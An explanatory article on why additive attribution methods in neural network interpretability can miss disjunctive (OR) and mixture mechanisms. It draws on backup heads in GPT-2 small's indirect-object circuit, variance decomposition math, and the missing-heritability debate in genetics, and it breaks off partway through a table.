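# Why additive attribution methods can miss disjunctive mechanisms inside neural networks

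## What additive attribution measures, and the terms needed from genetics

Much research on how neural networks work tries to measure how much each internal part contributes to an output. The most common approach, additive attribution, gives each part one score and treats the joint effect of several parts as the sum of their scores. A lamp that either of two switches can light shows how this can fail. With both switches on, turning off either one alone changes nothing, so each scores zero. The scores sum to zero, but turning off both switches puts the lamp out.

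The lamp is a disjunctive mechanism (OR), in which any one of several routes is enough to produce the behaviour. A conjunctive mechanism (AND) needs all of its parts at once, as when two switches sit one after the other on the same wire. In that case the single scores err in the opposite direction, because turning off either switch removes all the light. Each switch therefore scores 1, and the scores sum to 2, although the lamp's output is only 1.

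The size of this error is the interaction between the two parts, which is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The interaction is 1 − 0 = 1 for the OR and 1 − 2 = −1 for the AND. A product of two signals is a graded AND. If the output is a × b, and removal changes the signals to a₀ and b₀, the interaction is −(a − a₀)(b − b₀), which is large when both signals change a lot and zero when either doesn't change. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the general definition that a set of variables interacts when the output can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the variables.

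In a mixture mechanism, different inputs go through different routes. Suppose one switch works the lamp on weekdays and the other at weekends. Averaged over the week, the switches score 5/7 and 2/7, which sum to 1, the loss from turning off both. These averages are correct, but they don't describe any single day, because only one switch works the lamp each day. The interaction is between a switch and the day, so a test for interactions between pairs of switches finds none.

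### Components and the residual stream

Most current work of this kind concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Layer by layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLP layers) transform the vector at each position separately. Both take the stream as input and add their outputs to it. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens. A component is any part of a network that a researcher can score or alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single learned feature.

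Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the property that makes additive scores so natural here. The residual stream at any layer is simply a sum:

h = h₀ + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …

where h₀ is the token's initial vector. The heads within one layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up too. It is tempting to conclude that the effects of components must also add. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why they need not: a change to one layer's output changes the input of every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly, so the terms further along the sum change as well.

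Two MLP neurons can compute the same OR as the lamp. Suppose heads A and B each write either 0 or 1 along the same direction, so that the residual stream holds a + b. A standard neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the first neuron receives a + b and the second receives a + b − 1, then the first output minus the second is 1 when one or both heads write a 1, and 0 otherwise. The heads' writes add exactly, but their effects on the result combine as an OR. The second neuron alone computes an AND. Products arise just as easily, because an attention head multiplies the information it copies from a token by an attention weight that depends on other signals.

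### Four tools and where each one adds

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, the numbers inside the network during a run. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe computes w·h + b by multiplying each number in the activation h by a learned weight, summing the results and adding a constant b. Researchers read a good prediction as a sign that the network has learned information relevant to the property (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021), though later layers may never use that information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch misuse. The linear probe in that paper's comparison averages w·h over all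 the tokens of a prompt. A linear probe therefore adds over the coordinates of an activation, and sometimes over tokens. When h comes from the residual stream, the score also splits exactly into one share for each component that wrote to the stream.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the network's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher might copy one MLP layer's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and measure how far the logits shift from Rome towards Paris. This is called noising if the Colosseum prompt is treated as the clean input and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one. Noising puts a component's corrupted value into a clean run to test whether its clean value was necessary.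 Denoising puts the clean value into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. Removal, or ablation, works like noising but uses a stand-in value such as zero or the component's average.

Noising and denoising give different results for the same mechanism. Noising one route of an OR has no effect, because the other route still carries the clean signal, but denoising either route restores the behaviour. With an AND, noising either part removes the behaviour, but denoising one part alone doesn't restore it. Denoising still doesn't make the scores of an OR additive. If the lamp starts dark, each switch scores 1, so the total is again 2 even though the lamp's output is 1.

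When a researcher patches a single component, the rest of the network still runs with all its non-linearities. Additivity enters only afterwards, when the researcher ranks components by their single scores, keeps the highest and assumes that the others, each negligible alone, are negligible together. This ranking leaves out all interactions between components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of their single noising scores plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more.

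Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient-based, first-order estimate. The procedure in Nanda's *Attribution Patching* runs the clean and corrupted inputs once each, then makes one backward pass to get the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. A component's score is the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, multiplied coordinate by coordinate by the gradient and summed. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, on a 100-token prompt. The method assumes that the output responds linearly to changes in activations. Its scores therefore add within a component by construction, and the scores of all heads in one attention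 layer sum exactly to the layer's score. Nanda points out that scores don't add this way across layers, because later activations already depend on earlier ones.

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions whose weighted sum approximates an activation: h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the weights z equal to zero. The usual kind is a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its standard training objective, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Researchers then study the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name the concept they share. The reconstruction is additive, but the encoder that computes the weights is non-linear, so one weight can depend on a combination of signals. The standard objective depends only on the size of the weights and how closely the sum matches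 the activation, not on whether later layers combine two features by addition, multiplication or an OR.

### The genetic vocabulary

Geneticists also score parts one at a time and add up the results. A locus is a position in the genome, and a variant is one of the forms the DNA can take there, often differing from the alternative by a single letter. A person's genotype is the set of variants they carry. A trait is any characteristic that varies between people, such as height or the presence of a disease. In a genome-wide association study, researchers read many loci in many people and test each variant separately to see whether its carriers differ in the trait. Such studies model the effects of several variants as a linear combination, according to *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes*, and leave out any effects the variants have only when they occur together.

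Additive models leave out epistasis, the interaction between genetic variants in their effect on a trait. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* distinguishes two senses. Functional epistasis means that two genes interact mechanistically inside a cell. Statistical epistasis is a departure from additivity in a model of a population, and its size depends on how common the variants are. A functional interaction can produce very little statistical epistasis if hardly anyone carries both variants.

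Heritability is the share of a trait's variance across a population that genetic differences explain. Narrow-sense heritability counts only the variance explained by adding up the effects of individual variants, while broad-sense heritability counts the variance explained by genes in any combination. *Open problems in human trait genetics* describes how estimates from twins are generally well above estimates from measured genotypes, which exceed what scores built from discovered variants can explain. Geneticists call this shortfall missing heritability, and *Considerations in the search for epistasis* lists epistasis among several possible causes.

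These terms carry over to networks as follows.

| In genetics | In a network |
|---|---|
| Locus | Component |
| Genotype at a locus | State of the component, for example intact or removed |
| Trait | Output metric |
| Effect of one variant | Single-component score |
| Epistasis | Interaction between components |
| One person | One run, with its own set of removed components |
| Population | All the runs in the experiment |

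The last two rows describe a random-mask experiment, in which a researcher switches off a random subset of components on each run and records the output. The analogy with genetics weakens here, because network researchers have the advantage of setting components to any state they choose, while geneticists must study human populations as they are. If two unrelated variants each occur in one person in a hundred, only about one person in ten thousand carries both. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a researcher can remove every pair in turn. Tsang and colleagues trace factorial designs, which are experiments that observe every combination of settings, to nineteenth-century agricultural research at Rothamsted in England. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s that only such designs could reveal interactions.

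The apparent size of a statistical interaction depends on how often the researcher chooses to remove each component, so a figure for it means little without the removal rates. Removal is also less clearly defined than carrying a genetic variant, because replacing a component's value with zero, an average or a corrupted value can give different scores. Some replacements also put the network into states that no real input produces, whereas every genotype in a human study comes from a living person.

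### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The standard test case for these problems comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studthe way GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The output metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, here John. Over 100,000 such prompts it averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

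Wang and colleagues found that the model identifies all the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They assigned 26 heads to seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the subject's name to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another method, using the output of the previous-token heads |
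| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the attention of the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the backups while checking that they had missed no copies of the name movers. They removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over, and the team labelled the eight with the largest direct effect as backups. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network,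 but they did not test this.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which is a useful approximation. To match a backup head more closely, the lamp's second switch would have to be mostly off and turn on when the first goes off. In self-repair, later components change their behaviour to compensate for a removed one, which hides the removed component's importance much as a second active route does.

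An explanation can omit the backups and still pass the usual test of whether the chosen heads alone reproduce the model's performance. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller set of heads without the backups and the negative name movers. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete set of 26 heads fell short by 0.46. They describe the general problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits and joins their results with an OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so a researcher who has found one gets no sign that the other exists. To address this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the explanation and the model and compared what was left.

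GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards. It is still used for this purpose because few published circuits are based on removing whole groups of heads, and most later work has ranked components one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who have since measured interactions among the model's heads, consider the IOI circuit the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model.

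## Calculating how much of a mechanism an additive score can see

Each of the lamp's switches scores zero if both start on and 1 if both start off, so we can learn little from a single starting state about how well additive scores describe the mechanism in general. A broader measure is the additive share, the fraction of the output's variance that a sum of single-input effects can explain when the inputs vary at random.

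### Splitting the variance

Let f(x₁, …, xₙ) be the output, where each input x is either the value of a signal or the on/off state of a component. If the inputs vary independently, f splits into

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the mean output. The single term fᵢ is the change in the expected output once xᵢ is known, or E[f | xᵢ] − f₀. The pairwise term fᵢⱼ is what remains of E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] after subtracting f₀ and the two single terms, and higher terms follow the same pattern. Statisticians call this functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace it to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948 and Ilya Sobol' in 1969. When the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of their variances. The additive variance is the part of that sum from the single terms, and the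 interaction variance is the rest.

The calculation is easy when each input is 1 (on) with probability p and 0 (off) with probability q = 1 − p. We first write f as a polynomial in the centred inputs xᵢ − p. Each centred input has variance pq, so a product of k different ones has variance (pq)ᵏ and, with coefficient c, contributes c²(pq)ᵏ to the variance of f. Dividing each centred input by √(pq) produces the p-biased Fourier basis, which *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) gives in full. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows that the constant and single terms form the best additive approximation to f when each state is weighted by its probability, so the additive share is the R² of the best linear fit.

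The meaning of p depends on the method. For a probe, p is how often a signal is present across a set of texts. In a random-mask experiment, it is how often the researcher leaves a component on.

### OR and AND

The lamp is dark only when both switches are off, so its output is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Writing each 1 − xᵢ as q − (xᵢ − p) and multiplying out gives

f = (1 − q²) + q(x₁ − p) + q(x₂ − p) − (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

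Each single term contributes q² × pq, so the additive variance is 2pq³. The last term has coefficient −1, so the interaction variance is p²q². (This coefficient is the interaction between the switches with its sign reversed, because it measures gains from switching on rather than losses from removal.) The two variances add up to pq²(1 + q), which matches the total variance, q²(1 − q²), of a lamp that is lit with probability 1 − q². Dividing 2pq³ by this total gives an additive share of 2q/(1 + q).

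| Probability that each switch is on | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |

The interaction variance is the same in the first and last rows, but the additive variance falls by a factor of 81 because a switch changes the output only when the other one is off.

A standard result in genetics confirms these formulas. A dominant gene is an OR, since a copy from either parent is enough to produce the trait. For a trait that takes the value a with the dominant gene and −a without it, *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) gives an additive variance of 8p(1 − p)³a² and a remainder of 4p²(1 − p)²a². These are the lamp's two variances multiplied by 4a², because the output changes by 2a instead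 of 1.

The same expansion works for n switches. The output is 1 minus the product of all the terms q − (xᵢ − p), so a set of k switches has a coefficient of qⁿ⁻ᵏ, apart from its sign, and contributes pᵏq²ⁿ⁻ᵏ to the variance. Adding up all the sets of size k and dividing by the total variance, qⁿ(1 − qⁿ), gives

share of order k = (number of sets of size k) × pᵏqⁿ⁻ᵏ / (1 − qⁿ)

This is the probability that exactly k switches are on, given that the lamp is lit. The additive share of an OR is therefore the fraction of lit cases in which exactly one switch is on. At p = 0.5 it equals n/(2ⁿ − 1).

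| Switches in the OR | Additive share at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 18% |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 16% | 0.045% |
| 8 | 67% | 3.1% | 0.00007% |

Scoring every pair as well still leaves most of the variance unexplained. With eight switches at p = 0.5, the pairwise terms account for another 28/255 of the variance, or 11%, and the remaining 86% lies in sets of three or more switches.

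An AND behaves like an OR with on and off exchanged, so the formula for two switches becomes 2p/(1 + p). The additive share now rises with p instead of falling, from 18% at p = 0.1 to 67% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.9. At p = 0.5 the OR and the AND have the same additive share, and only the sign of the pairwise coefficient distinguishes them.

### XOR and majority votes

An XOR is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, like a staircase light with a switch on each floor. At p = 0.5, knowing one input doesn't help predict the output, so both single-input terms are zero and so is the additive share. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) codes on and off as −1 and 1, which turns an XOR into the product x₁x₂. An XOR of n inputs is then a single n-way term, so scores for smaller groups of inputs explain none of its variance.

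The additive share of a two-input XOR is zero only at p = 0.5. In general, it is (1 − 4pq)/(1 − 2pq), which is 78% at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. When one input nearly always has the same value, flipping the other has a predictable effect on the output.

Pairwise terms can vanish too, as they do in a majority vote among three inputs. In the −1 and 1 coding, O'Donnell and Tan expand this vote as ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. Squaring the coefficients gives an additive share of 75% at p = 0.5, with the other 25% in the three-way term. (The lecture notes give one half for each, by an arithmetic slip.) This leaves no variance for pairs, yet any two of the inputs interact. They form an OR when the third input is on and an AND when it is off, and these two cases cancel at p = 0.5. For inputs coded 0 and 1, Marichal and Mathonet give the pairwise coefficient as 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that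 the third input is on. At p = 0.9 the coefficient is −0.8, so a pair that seemed not to interact at p = 0.5 now looks much like an OR.

Inputs to trained models can also matter mostly through interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) decomposed a model of California house prices built from decision trees. Median income had almost no effect by itself but a strong one with its interactions included, particularly those with latitude and longitude.

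### Products of signals

Suppose the output is a × b, where the two signals are independent and each has mean m and variance 1. Writing a = m + u and b = m + v gives

ab = m² + mu + mv + uv

The two single terms have variance m² each, and the product uv has variance 1. The additive share is therefore 2m²/(2m² + 1). It is 0% when the mean m is 0, 67% when m = 1 and 95% when m = 3. A signal that varies little relative to its mean acts almost as a constant multiplier, so the product is nearly linear in the other signal.

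Hoyt and Owen provide a way to check this with the mean dimension, the average number of inputs in a term, weighted by the term's variance. An additive function has mean dimension 1. For this product, their general formula reduces to (2m² + 2)/(2m² + 1), and counting the single terms once and the pairwise term twice gives the same result. The AND is a special case of the product. Scaling an on/off input to unit variance gives it a mean of √(p/q), and substituting this for m in the single terms' share of the variance, 2m²/(2m² + 1), gives 2p/(1 + p).

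The means also determine which signal gets the credit. The coefficient of the single term for b is the mean of a, and the coefficient of the single term for a is the mean of b. For example, an attention head multiplies a copied signal by an attention weight. If the two are independent and the copied signal averages zero, the copied signal receives some additive credit, because attention weights are never negative and their mean is above zero. The attention weight receives none, even though nothing would reach the output without it.

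### Mixtures of routes

Suppose a mixture mechanism has k equally likely routes, each carrying an independent signal sᵢ with mean zero and variance 1. The output is the signal on the chosen route R, so its variance is also 1.

Knowing sᵢ changes the expected output by sᵢ/k, because route i is in use 1/k of the time. Each of these terms has variance 1/k², and all k together have variance 1/k. Knowing the route without its signal does not change the expected output, because every signal averages zero. The additive share is therefore 1/k, which is 50% for two routes and 10% for ten.

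All the remaining variance comes from interactions between a signal and the route variable, like those between the lamp's switches and the day of the week. If the researcher knows the route and analyses each group of texts separately, the additive share within each group is 100%.

When the routes are used with unequal probability, the additive share is the sum of their squared probabilities. For a common route used 90% of the time and a rare one used 10%, the share is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. The rare route accounts for a tenth of the output's variance but adds only one percentage point to the share, so a researcher could easily mistake the rare route for noise around a good linear fit.

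### Why a good linear fit does not show an additive mechanism

The same lamp is 95% additive when its switches are mostly off and 18% additive when they are mostly on. The additive share therefore depends on both the mechanism and the distribution of its inputs. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) notes that a function's Fourier expansion changes with the input distribution, and *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* makes a similar point about the frequencies of genetic variants.

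Reversing the comparison shows the ambiguity. If the true mechanism is the sum x₁ + x₂ and we fit it with a single OR variable, then at p = 0.1 the OR explains 95% of the variance in the sum, exactly as much as the sum explains of the OR. The two figures match because, by symmetry, the best additive fit to the OR is a rescaled x₁ + x₂, and the R² between two variables is the same in both directions. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits*, trace the usual preference for additive explanations to a regression that fits the additive term first and credits it with any variance it shares with the other terms.

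A fit with a high R² can also be badly wrong in rare states. At p = 0.1, the best additive fit predicts an output of 0.01 with both switches off, 0.91 with one on and 1.81 with both on. The last prediction should be 1, but both switches are on in only 1% of cases, so the error has little effect on R². At p = 0.9, the fit predicts 0.81 with both switches off, when the lamp is dark and the output should be 0.

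If one of the four combinations of two on/off inputs never occurs, an additive function can fit the other three exactly, because it has three adjustable numbers (a constant and two weights). An OR of two routes that are never active together is therefore fully additive on the available data. The same is true if the routes are always active together, but then any two weights that sum to 1 fit equally well, so the data don't determine how to divide the credit.

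Signals in natural text often depend on each other in this way, which undermines the variance split because its terms may be correlated. Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated target that depends on three of four inputs. They raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.9 and decomposed a fitted model at one data point. In the version of the decomposition that accounts for the correlation, all four inputs then had equally high individual effects, including the one the target does not depend on. Random masks avoid this problem because the researcher draws each component's state independently.

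The choice of output also matters. Hoyt and Owen trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with 98.5% accuracy, and measured the mean dimension of its ten outputs under 13 distributions of independent pixels. For the logits, it ranged from 1.35 to 1.92. An interaction involves at least two pixels, so the additive share must be at least 2 minus the mean dimension. The additive share is therefore at least 65% at the low end of the range and at least 8% at the high end.

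The values were much higher after softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities. With pixels drawn from images of the digit 1, the mean dimension of the output for 0 rose from 1.48 to 36.12. Hoyt and Owen attribute the increase to softmax exponentiating the logits, which turns sums into products. Independently drawn pixels don't form realistic digits, so these measurements are limited to unnatural images.

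### Why single removals from an intact network miss an OR

In the lamp's expansion, the coefficient of each single term is q. This is the average effect of turning on one switch, which changes the output by 1 if the other switch is off and by 0 otherwise. With n switches, the coefficient is qⁿ⁻¹. When p is near 0, the coefficient is close to 1, the score for turning on one switch when all are off. When p is near 1, it is close to 0, the score for turning off one switch when all are on. An intact network with all its routes active corresponds to the second case. If two routes are each on 99% of the time, the additive share is about 2%.

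At the extreme itself nothing varies, so there is no variance to split. What remains is an expansion around one fixed state, which *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls the anchored decomposition. It doesn't require independent inputs. Let r₁ and r₂ equal 1 when a researcher removes the corresponding component and 0 otherwise. Around the intact state, the three mechanisms are then

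OR = 1 − r₁r₂

AND = 1 − r₁ − r₂ + r₁r₂

XOR = r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁r₂

The OR has no single-removal term, so measuring single removals more precisely can't reveal it. Single removals do reveal both parts of an AND and both parts of an XOR, even though the XOR's average effects are zero at p = 0.5. A zero score from patching can therefore have a different cause from a zero score from a regression.

Fumagalli and colleagues call an input's effect when added to an empty baseline its pure effect, and its effect measured by removing it from the full set of inputs its full effect. The two can have opposite signs. They tested a language model that rates film reviews on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the rating when it was the only word present, yet its full effect was positive. It raises the rating by offsetting "bad", which it can do only when the other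 words are present.

Shapley values, a widely used scoring method from game theory, don't depend on a single starting state. Marichal and Mathonet show that an input's Shapley value is its average effect at each p, averaged over every p from 0 to 1. Each switch in an OR of n switches scores 1/n, so the scores now sum to the correct total and no route gets zero. However, each part of an n-way AND also scores 1/n, so Shapley values can't distinguish routes that can replace one another from parts that are all required.

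Removing components more often makes an OR easier to see in single-component scores, such as those from a regression on random masks. If a researcher removes each component with probability r, the additive share for two routes is 2r/(1 + r), which reaches one half at r = 1/3. With five routes, reaching one half requires removing each one about 74% of the time. All five are then off together in about 22% of runs, compared with one in 100,000 at a removal rate of 10%.

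## What the missing heritability dispute showed about hidden interactions

Human geneticists have to work with the variant frequencies that evolution produced, and for more than a decade they have disagreed about how much interaction might go undetected in their data. Height was the standard example. Kasapi and Stephan (2018), in *Missing Heritability, Ten Years on*, recall that around 2008 the 40 loci then linked to height explained 5% of its variance, although its estimated heritability was about 80%. The suggested explanations included undiscovered variants with small effects, rare variants, interactions, shared family environment and an overestimate of heritability itself.

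### A sum of parts and a total inferred from relatives

The 5% is calculated from the bottom up, one variant at a time. Geneticists count how many copies of a variant each person carries (0, 1 or 2) and regress the trait on that number, which gives the variant's additive effect β. If the variant has frequency f and the trait has variance 1, the variant explains 2f(1 − f)β² of the variance. This is the single-term variance from the lamp's expansion, doubled because everyone has two copies of each locus. If variants occur independently of one another, their contributions add up.

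The 80% is a top-down figure. Since nobody knew all the variants, geneticists inferred their combined effect from how closely relatives resemble each other. The usual method compares identical twins, who share all their variants, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. Let rMZ and rDZ be the correlations of the trait within identical (monozygotic) and fraternal (dizygotic) pairs. If genes act additively and both kinds of twins share their environment equally, then

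rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

where A is the additive heritability and C is the share of variance due to the twins' common environment. Subtracting and doubling gives A = 2(rMZ − rDZ).

Interactions break this formula. Suppose pairs of variants at different loci contribute an interaction variance I. Identical twins share every such pair. Fraternal twins share each member of a pair about half the time, so they share both members only about a quarter of the time. The formula then gives

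2(rMZ − rDZ) = A + 2(I − ¼I) = A + 1.5I

An interaction among k variants has a weight of 2(1 − 1/2ᵏ), which approaches 2 as k grows. Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013) set out these weights in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis in Complex Traits* and show that interactions also lower the usual estimate of the shared environment, 2rDZ − rMZ. A trait with strong interactions therefore looks more heritable, and less dependent on family environment, than it is.

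Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *The mystery of missing heritability* that some heritability would still appear to be missing after geneticists had found every variant. As geneticists discover more variants, the bottom-up sum approaches A, but they compare it with the inflated twin estimate. Zuk and colleagues call the missing fraction, 1 − A/[2(rMZ − rDZ)], phantom heritability.

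### The limiting pathway model

To show that phantom heritability could be large, Zuk and colleagues needed a plausible mechanism. They argued that many biological processes run at the rate of their scarcest input. A cell that builds a protein complex from parts in fixed proportions, for example, can make only as many complexes as the rarest part allows. In their limiting pathway model, a trait is the minimum of k inputs:

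trait = min(Ψ₁, Ψ₂, …, Ψₖ)

Each input Ψ is a sum of many small variant effects plus an environmental term, and the inputs are independent. With one input (k = 1), the trait is purely additive. With more inputs, a variant affects the trait only when its pathway is the limiting one.

The worked example has four pathways. Genes account for half the variance of each input, and siblings share half of the environmental variance. The model gives twin correlations of 62.4% and 35.4%, so the apparent heritability is 2 × (62.4 − 35.4) = 54.0%. The true additive heritability is 25.4%. A geneticist who had found every variant would therefore explain 25.4/54.0, or 47%, of the apparent heritability. The other 53% would stay unexplained however many people joined the study. This phantom share approaches 100% as the number of pathways grows.

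Most of the genetic variance in this example is still additive. The shared environment accounts for 27% of the trait's variance, which leaves 62.4 − 27 = 35.4% for genes in any combination. The additive part, 25.4%, is 72% of that. The twin formula turns this moderate departure from additivity into a large gap between apparent and additive heritability. Part of the gap depends on the shared environment, because identical twins share interactions between genes and family environment more fully than fraternal twins do. If siblings shared no environment, the additive heritability would still be 25.4%, but the apparent heritability would fall to about 41% and the phantom share to about 38%.

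In the disease version of the model, a person becomes ill when the trait falls below a threshold. Since the trait is the minimum of its inputs, this happens whenever any one pathway falls below the threshold. Illness is therefore an OR of pathway failures, and health is an AND that needs every pathway. Zuk and colleagues give an example with three pathways, no shared environment and a disease that affects 1% of people. The apparent heritability is 49.0% and the additive heritability 21.2%, so 56.8% of the apparent heritability is phantom. (As is usual for diseases, these figures refer to liability, an unobserved continuous risk that geneticists assume lies behind the diagnosis.)

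When the disease is this rare, an OR is hard to distinguish from a mixture of diseases. Each pathway fails in about one person in 300, so about 99.7% of patients have exactly one failed pathway. Stringer and colleagues point out that the same mathematics could describe several diseases under one name. Each could be additive, and the apparent interaction would come from counting them as a single trait. They mention breast cancer, where researchers who separated tumours with and without oestrogen receptors found loci they had missed when studying all the patients together.

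Zuk and colleagues also applied the model to Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease for which researchers had found 71 loci. Under an additive model, the heritability is 50% and these loci explain 21.5% of it. A model with three pathways fits the disease's prevalence and the risk to siblings just as well, but its additive heritability is 18.6%, and the same loci explain about 58% of that. Phantom heritability then makes up 62.8% of the apparent heritability and accounts for 80% of the part that seemed to be missing. For schizophrenia, an additive model with no phantom heritability and a two-pathway model with 46% phantom heritability both fit the risks to several kinds of relatives.

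Such a mechanism would not be visible in ordinary data. With ten pathways or fewer, the trait's distribution is close to the normal curve that an additive trait would have, and the twin correlations fall within the range observed for real traits. Detecting an interaction between two variants can also require roughly 90 times as many people as detecting the variants themselves.

Zuk and colleagues presented the model as an existence proof, not as a claim about what usually happens. They said they did not attribute missing heritability "entirely, or even primarily" to interactions. They expected researchers to find many more variants and urged them to keep looking. They concluded more narrowly that the size of the shortfall does not measure how much undiscovered variants contribute, because the calculation assumes that effects are additive.

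### The case for mostly additive variance

Four years earlier, Hill and colleagues had argued that interactions between genes should produce little interaction variance in a natural population. Their argument depends on the frequencies of gene variants. When mutation and chance alone determine these frequencies, the density of variants at frequency p is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], so most variants are either rare or nearly universal. For many mechanisms, the additive share of the variance is small only at frequencies where the total variance is also small, so those cases add little to an average over many genes.

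The two-switch lamp, for example, has a far lower additive share when each switch is on 90% of the time than when each is on 10% of the time, but its total variance is also much smaller, at 0.010 compared with 0.154. Pooling one lamp of each kind gives an additive share of 90%, because nearly all the variance comes from the lamp whose switches are mostly off.

Hill and colleagues calculated the expected additive share of the genetic variance for several mechanisms. The last column of the table uses the distribution above for a population of 1,000.

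| Mechanism | All variants at 50% | All frequencies equally likely | Mostly rare or nearly universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two loci | 27% | 56% | 75% |
| AND of two loci | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| Graded XOR of two loci | 0% | 67% | 92% |
| OR of 100 loci | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 27% for two loci matches the formula for an OR of n switches at p = 0.5, which is n/(2ⁿ − 1). Two loci with two copies each make four switches, and 4/15 is about 27%. The last row is an important exception, because with 100 interchangeable loci no realistic distribution of frequencies makes the variance additive. Hill and colleagues dismiss such extreme mechanisms for other reasons, chiefly that these mechanisms can't explain why siblings resemble each other or why traits respond steadily to selective breeding.

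Hill and colleagues also collected twin correlations for 86 human traits from one Australian laboratory. The averages were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio expected for a purely additive trait with no shared environment. Interactions raise the ratio and shared environment lowers it, so the two could cancel out, but Hill and colleagues thought it unlikely that they would cancel so exactly. Zuk and colleagues replied that individual traits vary widely around the average, and that the twin correlations in their own models were well within the range of the 86 traits.

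A more direct test of the frequency argument would compare populations in which the same genes have different frequencies. Hill and colleagues found such data for maize yield. In crosses between two inbred lines, every variant that differs between the lines starts at a frequency of one half. Additive variance made up about 50% of the genetic variance in these crosses and 57% in ordinary outbred populations. The difference is in the predicted direction, but they considered it inconclusive.

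Stringer and colleagues challenged the limiting pathway model itself. They adjusted it to match the twin correlations of three real traits and calculated how much shared environment it would require. The table gives their results for four pathways.

| Trait | Apparent heritability | Phantom share | Shared environment required | Phantom share if pathways correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-fat dairy intake | 20% | 30% | 6% | 13% |
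| Triglycerides in blood | 54% | 49% | 16% | 28% |
| Height | 84% | 61% | 39% | 43% |

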